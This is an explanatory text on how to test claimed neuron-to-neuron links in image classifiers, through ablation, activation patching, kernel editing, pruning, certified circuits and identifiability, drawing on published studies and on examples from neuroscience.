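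Of the graphs in the table, only explanatory graphs record how the linked concepts are arranged in space. In the others, a strong link from wheels to cars could come from a car detector that needs wheels at the bottom or from one that accepts them anywhere. Measuring influence on real images therefore solves one problem with reading weights but loses the spatial information in the kernels, which is one of the main advantages of reading weights.

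The differences in sign can make methods disagree completely about one pair of neurons. Suppose a fur neuron inhibits a car neuron with a weight of −1, and the car neuron's other inputs and bias come to 4 on each of four photographs:

| Photograph | Fur neuron | Car neuron | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | −3 |

Attribution gives a negative link on three of the photographs. The sensitivity score in Granular Concept Circuits gives no link, because silencing the fur neuron only raises the car neuron's activation. The rank correlation is −1. ConceptFlow takes the absolute value, so it would report the strongest possible link if the two neurons' concept scores followed their activations.

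Inhibition was essential to the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues described in InceptionV1, where the pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other. Both Granular Concept Circuits and the circuits that Ding and colleagues trace would leave out that inhibition. The remaining circuit would look the same as one that only adds up evidence for a dog's head facing either way.

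## How a claimed link can be tested

Different methods for finding links can give completely different results for the same pair of neurons, so a proposed link needs a test that doesn't depend on the method that found it. Most such tests change something inside the network, such as by switching off a neuron or editing a kernel, and compare the result with what should happen if the link is real.

Take the claim that a wheel neuron helps to activate a car neuron. A test may show four different things about it:

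- *Necessity*: without the wheel neuron, the car neuron responds less to cars.
- *Sufficiency*: the wheel neuron and the other named inputs activate the car neuron even when everything else is off.
- *Specificity*: switching off the wheel neuron affects the car neuron much more than it affects unrelated neurons.
- *Route*: the effect passes through the stated kernel rather than through other neurons.

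Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give formulas for necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Applied to a single neuron, they are roughly

```
necessity   = 1 − (response with the part off) / (normal response)
sufficiency = (response with everything else off) / (normal response)
specificity = |effect on the target| / Σ |effects on the target and the controls|
```

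Suppose the car neuron averages 10 on photographs of cars. If switching off the wheel neuron lowers that average by 4, the wheel neuron has a necessity of 4/10 = 0.4. If the car neuron averages 7 with every input except the window and wheel neurons switched off, those two inputs have a sufficiency of 7/10 = 0.7. If switching off the wheel neuron also lowers a truck neuron by 3 and a dog neuron by 1, its specificity for cars is 4/(4 + 3 + 1) = 0.5. Leaving the truck neuron out of the controls would raise the specificity to 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the figure means little unless one knows which neurons were used as controls.

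Removing almost any part of a network does some damage, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each result with the effect of removing random parts of the same size. They also write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. Their survey is mostly about language models, so the range may differ for image classifiers.

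### Ablation and the links it misses

*Ablation* means switching off part of a network to see what changes. To measure the effect of neuron A on neuron B:

1. Run a set of photographs through the network and record B's activations.
2. Choose a replacement value for A. Common choices are zero, A's average over many photographs, and A's value on an unrelated photograph.
3. Run the same photographs again with A held at that value.
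4. Subtract B's new activations from the old ones.

Ablation can miss a link completely if two neurons do the same job. Suppose B = max(A1, A2), and both inputs are 1:

| Ablated | A1 | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who tests one neuron at a time would conclude that neither affects B. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces the problem to the definition of a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it, then by that definition neither rock caused the bottle to break.

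A class probability can hide a link in much the same way. Suppose the raw score for "car" is 10 points above that of its only rival, and two neurons contribute 5 points each to this lead. Softmax turns a lead of 10 into a probability of 0.99995, a lead of 5 into 0.993 and a lead of 0 into 0.5. Removing one neuron halves the lead but barely changes the probability, a problem that measuring the raw score avoids.

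Mueller acknowledges that no one had found complete redundancy of this kind in large language models. When two neurons have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing either neuron makes a measurable difference. The same is probably true of most inputs to a convolutional neuron, since the neuron sums them.

Backup neurons are better documented, at least in language models. A made-up pair shows how they work:

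```
A2 = max(0, 0.6 − A1)
B  = A1 + A2
```

Suppose neurons A1 and A2 both excite neuron B, and A1 inhibits A2. When A1 is 1, A2 is 0 and B is 1. Ablating A1 removes the inhibition, so A2 rises to 0.6 and B falls only to 0.6. The test therefore underestimates A1's effect on B. Ablating A2 changes nothing while A1 is active, so A2's effect on B shows only when A1 is off. Neurons that inhibit each other, like those in the left and right pathways of InceptionV1's dog-head circuit, could behave like this.

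Testing combinations would find these links, but a layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs and far too many larger groups to try. Mueller recommends a method that requires fewer tests, which is to ablate a neuron where it is active and also activate it where it is not. In the first example, setting A1 to 1 when both inputs are 0 raises B from 0 to 1, which reveals the link that ablation missed.

### States the network never meets

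An ablation can also exaggerate a neuron's importance, because the replacement value may not be neutral. InceptionV1's neuron for the absence of colour takes mostly negative input from colour detectors. Setting those detectors to zero for a photograph of a red car activates that neuron, so the later layers receive positive evidence that the car is grey. If another branch still carries the red, they receive evidence for both colours at the same place, which no photograph would produce. A drop in the "car" score may then come from this conflict rather than from the missing colour information.

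Replacing activations with their averages can also put the network in a state that no input produces. Mueller cites an example from Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the circle's centre, which is never the pair's actual state. Values from another photograph are ones that each neuron does take on a real input, though their combination with the rest of the network may still be new.

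Removing a neuron means replacing its activation with another value, and no replacement is fully neutral. If using zero, the neuron's average activation, or its activation on another input gives about the same effect, the choice probably doesn't matter much. If the effects differ, their size depends as much on the replacement as on the link.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* keeps the replacement values realistic by taking them from a closely matched input. For the wheel neuron, the steps could be:

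1. Run a photograph of a car and record the car neuron's activation, say 10.
2. Run a copy in which the wheels have been painted over. The activation is now 4.
3. Run the copy again, but give the wheel neuron the activations it had on the original. The car neuron rises to 8.5.
4. Divide the recovery by the original loss: (8.5 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 0.75.

The wheel neuron therefore accounts for three quarters of the change caused by painting over the wheels. One can also reverse the test by running the network on the original photograph with the wheel neuron's activations from the painted-over copy.

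The two directions together can settle something that the weights left open, namely whether a car neuron needs both windows and wheels. Suppose that each input is 1 in the intact photograph and 0 in a copy without either:

| | Remove one input from the intact photograph | Restore one input to the damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: max(A1, A2) | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Both needed: max(0, A1 + A2 − 1) | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

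Matched pairs are easier to make from sentences than from photographs. Mueller's example changes "The manager" to "The managers", which reverses whether "is" or "are" should follow and changes little else. Painting over a wheel in a photograph also changes the car's outline and may leave visible traces. Žukowska et al. (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, automate the making of pairs for vision transformers. They locate the object in the image, remove the information specific to its class and fill in the gap. They then give the connections in a proposed circuit their activations from the original image, while the other connections keep theirs from the altered one. If the circuit is right, the original behaviour should return.

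Patching a connection instead of a whole neuron also tests how much of an effect travels by that route. The experimenter changes the wheel neuron's activation only in the sum that the car neuron computes, and every other neuron still receives the original value. If changing the wheel neuron's activation everywhere lowers the car neuron's activation by 4, but changing it only in this sum lowers the car neuron's activation by 1, most of the effect takes other routes.

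Testing every step of a chain does not test the chain as a whole. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he did not survive because of the boulder. In a network, A can affect B and B can affect C, yet A may have no overall effect on C because its effect through another path cancels its effect through B. This can't happen if A can affect C only through B, but a single neuron is rarely the only path. So tests of the links from edges to wheels and from wheels to cars don't show that edges affect the car neuron.

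The opposite mistake is to test every neuron only against the final output. Mueller reran a search for circuits in a small language model that continues numbered lists. The original search had kept only features that affected the predicted word, and it found no inputs to one of them, a feature for the next item in a sequence. When Mueller made that feature the target, the search found a chain from features for particular numbers to features for number sequences and then for increasing sequences. A test of composition in a classifier therefore has to measure the effect on the neuron that supposedly detects the whole, because a wheel neuron can strongly affect a car neuron while barely changing the "car" score.

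### Editing the weights

Ablating a neuron removes its effect on every neuron that reads it. Editing a kernel changes one link and leaves the rest alone:

1. Write down what the claimed circuit predicts for the edited weights.
2. Copy the network and change only the kernel in question, by setting it to zero, flipping it or exchanging it with another.
3. Run images for which the edited and unedited networks should differ, and others for which they should not.
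4. Make the same edit to kernels that the claim doesn't mention, as a control.

The made-up car detector from earlier had positive weights for windows at the top and for wheels at the bottom. Flipping both kernels vertically should make it respond to upside-down cars and ignore upright ones. A jumble detector has much the same weights at every position, so flipping its kernels should change little. Flipping therefore tests whether the detector depends on how the parts are arranged, which ablating the wheel neuron cannot reveal. A researcher made a more extensive change of this kind by writing curve detectors by hand, which replaced all the weights of a circuit.

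### Pruning a network down to one feature

Ablating a neuron tests whether it is necessary, but testing whether a proposed circuit is sufficient requires removing everything else. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, did this for single neurons in AlexNet, VGG-11, an Inception network and ResNet-18, all trained on ImageNet. They chose a target neuron, scored every kernel that could affect it, and set the lowest-scoring kernels to zero without retraining. Retraining could have produced a circuit that the original network did not contain.

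Their preferred score is activation times gradient, calculated for kernels:

```
score = average over positions p of  | a(p) · ∂f/∂a(p) |
```

Here a(p) is what the kernel contributes at position p, and f is the target neuron's response.

Hamblin and colleagues compared the responses of 60 neurons per network to 2,000 photographs before and after pruning. Pruning by this score or by either of two similar ones preserved the responses about equally well, and all three did better than keeping the largest weights. This is direct evidence, in several convolutional networks, that the size of a weight is a worse guide to a link than these scores are.

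They then pruned circuits for all 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. In a version trained to use few kernels, every neuron's responses still had a correlation above 0.99 with the originals after half the kernels were removed. With further pruning, neurons differed more and more, and a few kept their responses with only 0.1% of the kernels. One neuron in the third layer had 12,864 kernels leading to it, but 13 were enough for a close match, so the whole circuit fits in one diagram, from the pixels up. The neuron's feature visualization in the full network looks complicated, but the circuit mostly detects a magenta dot to the right of centre.

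The correlations somewhat overstate how well the circuit matches the original. Hamblin and colleagues measured them on the same photographs they had used to score the kernels, and a correlation ignores scale. A circuit whose output was always a tenth of the original would have a correlation of 1, but the next layer would receive a much weaker signal. The missing kernels may also matter on unusual images. So the 13 kernels are nearly sufficient to reproduce the pattern of responses to ordinary photographs, but the test doesn't show that each one is necessary.

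### Separate circuits within one neuron

The same method can also preserve a neuron's response to only some images. Hamblin and colleagues applied it to a polysemantic neuron in AlexNet's fifth layer that responds to the faces of terriers and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If the two share some hidden property, the kernels that preserve the response to terriers should preserve the response to cylinders equally well.

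As pruning became more severe, the terrier circuit lost its response to cylinders well before its response to terriers, and the cylinder circuit did the reverse. The two circuits shared first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. As a control, Hamblin and colleagues split the mixed images into random halves, and the circuits for the two halves were almost the same. Together, these results are good evidence that the neuron carries two features with separate inputs. The neuron may not be typical, since they had looked for neurons whose top images fell into distinct clusters.

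Hamblin and colleagues also studied a neuron in the fourth layer that seemed to detect concentric circles. They drew quarter-circle arcs of many sizes at many angles and pruned the network to preserve the neuron's response to one of them. The resulting circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes, but no longer to arcs at other angles. A circuit for an arc at a different angle behaved the same way, and the two circuits shared less than a tenth of their kernels. The circle detector therefore uses separate circuits for different pieces of a circle.

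Right-angled corners gave the neuron negative values before the ReLU, and the circuits responsible were again specific to an angle. So the network appears to combine excitation from arcs with inhibition from corners. The weights of InceptionV1's curve detectors suggested a similar mixture, but here an intervention supports it. The parts are still pieces of a line, though, rather than object parts such as wheels or heads.

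### Finding circuits automatically

Hamblin and colleagues start from a neuron, whereas Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, start from a few example images of a concept and trace how strongly neurons in successive layers depend on each other. They report that changing the resulting circuits changes the network's output. In a poster with the same title, Rajaram describes two such changes. *Edge pruning* corrupts the connections between the circuit's first two layers, and *circuit pruning* removes all the circuit's neurons. Edge pruning tests links more directly, but the poster's practical example uses circuit pruning to protect the vision model CLIP against misleading text in an image. This shows that the removed neurons matter to CLIP's errors, but not that they are connected as the circuit diagram shows.

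Another method, *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025), first finds a small part of an image that is enough for the classification. For one photograph of a dog, about 5% of the pixels were enough for a ResNet-18, and its confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53 when the other pixels were blanked out. The method then draws a graph of the most active neurons, in which each link's score is the size of the kernel times the activity of the upstream neuron. The result with the masked image shows that the pixels are enough, but one would have to switch off everything outside the graph to show that the links are too.

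Automatic methods also depend on the example images. Replacing a few photographs of crocodiles with other photographs of crocodiles can change the circuit, which raises the suspicion that it describes the photographs more than the concept. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this with a mathematical guarantee. For vision, their method decides which neurons belong to the circuit for a class:

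1. Take 50 photographs of the class.
2. Make 1,000 random subsets, deleting each photograph with a probability of 0.6, so that about 20 remain in each.
3. Run an ordinary discovery method on every subset. It scores the neurons and keeps the top fraction of each layer.
4. Certify a neuron as "in" if it is selected in more than 95% of subsets, and as "out" if it is left out of more than 95%. Leave the undecided neurons out of the circuit.

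The guarantee follows from counting. A change to one photograph can affect only the subsets that contain it, which are about 40% of them. A neuron with over 95% of the votes therefore still has over 55% after the change. With two changed photographs, 1 − 0.6² = 64% of subsets could be affected, and the neuron could fall to 31%. In general, the number of changes that a neuron can survive is

```
r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down
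```

where τ is the required share of votes and p is the probability of deletion. With 0.95 and 0.6, this gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced photograph, with 99.9% confidence. Anani and colleagues also certified up to 59 changes. That requires deleting about 99% of the photographs, which leaves ten per subset from a collection of 1,000 but usually none or one from a collection of 50.

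Anani and colleagues describe the guarantee as meaning that the certified circuit stays the same. The counting argument supports a weaker claim, that a neuron can't switch from "in" to "out". Suppose a neuron is selected in every subset that doesn't contain one particular new photograph. After someone adds that photograph, the neuron is selected in only 60% of subsets. It keeps its majority, so it doesn't switch to "out", but it falls short of 95% and leaves the certified circuit.

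The certified circuits also did well in practice. Anani and colleagues switched off all the neurons outside a circuit in a ResNet-101 and measured how often the network still predicted the circuit's class. The table shows the average percentage over up to 100 classes, at the best circuit size for each method.

| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 | 95 |
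| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7 | 60 | 94 |
| Unusual poses, settings and weather (OOD-CV) | 20 | 73 | 93 |
| Blurred (ImageNet-C) | 57 | 72 | 92 |
| Objects from outside the thousand classes (ImageNet-O) | 81 | 93 | 98 |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits needed about 34% of the neurons, compared with 70% for the ordinary ones. The neurons that certification removed from a "digital watch" circuit mostly responded to hands and wrists.

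These accuracies are hard to interpret because each circuit was tested only on images of its own class. A damaged network that labels every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. It is suspicious that removing two thirds of the neurons raises accuracy from 7% to 94% on photographs that the full network usually misclassifies. The accuracy in the last row is 98% on ImageNet-O, whose objects belong to none of the network's classes, so the circuits presumably gave their own class to nearly every image filed under it. The results show that a circuit is sufficient to produce its class label, but testing its specificity, meaning whether it can tell that class from others, would require images of other classes.

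The vision version also doesn't certify any links. It selects neurons and then includes every connection between them. Žukowska et al. make the same objection to neuron-based methods in general, including this one. Anani and colleagues did certify connections in GPT-2, a language model, so the approach could be extended to kernels. Even then, stability would not show that a kernel has the effect a diagram claims.

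### When several circuits fit

Even perfect tests of sufficiency might not single out one explanation, because several circuits in a network can reproduce the same behaviour and several interpretations can fit the same circuit. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues called this a problem of *identifiability*, a term from statistics for whether the data could ever determine the answer.

The made-up dog-head circuit from earlier is active when there is evidence for a left-facing head (L) or a right-facing one (R), but not for both. Here is another way to get the same outputs:

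```
any  = max(0, L + R)
both = max(0, L + R − 1)
head = max(0, any − 2 · both)
```

| L | R | any | both | head | Earlier circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a network contained both sets of neurons, either could pass a test of sufficiency on these four inputs. The new circuit can also be interpreted in two ways, because the neuron "any" could indicate whether there is evidence for any direction, or it could count the directions that have evidence. When L and R are both 1, the first interpretation gives 1 − 2 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the second gives 2 − 2 = 0, so both predict the right output.

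One reply is that testing more inputs often breaks such ties. For example, when L and R are both 0.5, the earlier circuit outputs 0 and the new one outputs 1. Researchers can set activations to any value, so they have many more ways to separate rival explanations than someone who can see only inputs and outputs. They can also read the activation of "any" directly, and a value of 2 favours the count.

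A second reply is that if two circuits in one network can each produce the behaviour alone, there may be no need to choose between them. The correct description is that the network has both, and an ambiguity arises only if one insists on finding a single minimal circuit. Finally, rival explanations may agree on what matters for a given purpose. Both versions of the dog-head circuit respond to one direction at a time and not to a jumble of both, so a claim limited to those facts holds whichever version is right.

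These replies are strong for small circuits like those in the table. They are weaker for a car neuron with hundreds of inputs, because nobody can try all the combinations and the most informative activations may never occur in the network. People can also create misleading circuits on purpose. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) altered AlexNet and ResNet-50 to mislead someone interpreting them. Their first attack targeted feature visualizations, and circuits partly withstood it. A second attack, developed from the first, also manipulated the circuits.

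### Lessons from neuroscience

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the tools for looking inside networks have developed faster than agreement on what their results establish. They warn that every result depends on how it is measured, and they propose five principles. First, researchers should treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a direction, as a hypothesis. Second, they should distinguish information that a layer contains from information that later layers use. Third, they should distinguish a part's effect on behaviour from the specific job it does. Fourth, they should find out how those jobs depend on each other. Fifth, they should test which parts of the explanation hold in other conditions and other networks.

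Hu and colleagues use examples from neuroscience to show that a part of a system doesn't necessarily perform a function just because removing the part disrupts it. When researchers suddenly silence a certain region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once. After permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream, so the immediate effect overstates what the region itself does. An ablation in a trained classifier resembles the sudden case because the weights are fixed and the later layers cannot adapt to the missing input.

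A study of the mouse motor cortex shows why it can help to ablate two components together. Neurons in both hemispheres become active while a mouse prepares a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay. Either hemisphere can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one hemisphere at a time would have made each look dispensable, as in the example with max(A1, A2).

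Hu and colleagues see the same sequence of discoveries and corrections in research on convolutional networks, where researchers first found neurons that respond selectively to objects and later found that selectivity is a poor guide to how much a neuron matters for the task. Some interpretable neurons did matter when researchers intervened on them, but that had to be shown separately. The principles don't specify how much evidence is enough at each step or provide a way to prove that an explanation is unique. They do show that the car neuron still needs interventions to test what job it does and whether it depends on windows and wheels, because its label and kernels are evidence only about what it detects and what it could combine.

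### The same circuit in other networks

Replicating a link in other networks would guard against mistaking an accident of one training run for a general fact. In 2020, Olah and colleagues claimed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, but called their evidence anecdotal. They had seen a few simple features recur in several architectures. They wrote that establishing the claim for circuits would require finding the same structure in the weights of several models.

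Later work has supplied only parts of this. Hamblin and colleagues found that small circuits preserve single neurons in four different architectures, which suggests that sparse circuits are common. They did not match neurons between the networks, so the circuits may have been quite different. Anani and colleagues repeated their search with 40 random seeds and found almost the same neurons each time, with an average overlap of 0.97, where 1 is identical. But they changed only the random subsets of images and kept the network the same. This shows that the search is repeatable, but what it found could still be peculiar to that ResNet.

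The most relevant results are from language models. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training, tasks and model sizes, even when different components carried it out. If classifiers are similar, requiring two networks to have the same weights may be too strict. One network could detect dog heads through separate left and right pathways and another through the "any" and "both" neurons above. Both would combine evidence about direction, but their kernels would not match.

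A strict comparison already seems feasible for curves. Researchers could use drawn curves to find the neurons for each orientation in several independently trained networks, and only then look at the kernels between early and full curve detectors. If they instead chose the neurons because their kernels looked like arches, finding arches in every network would be no surprise.
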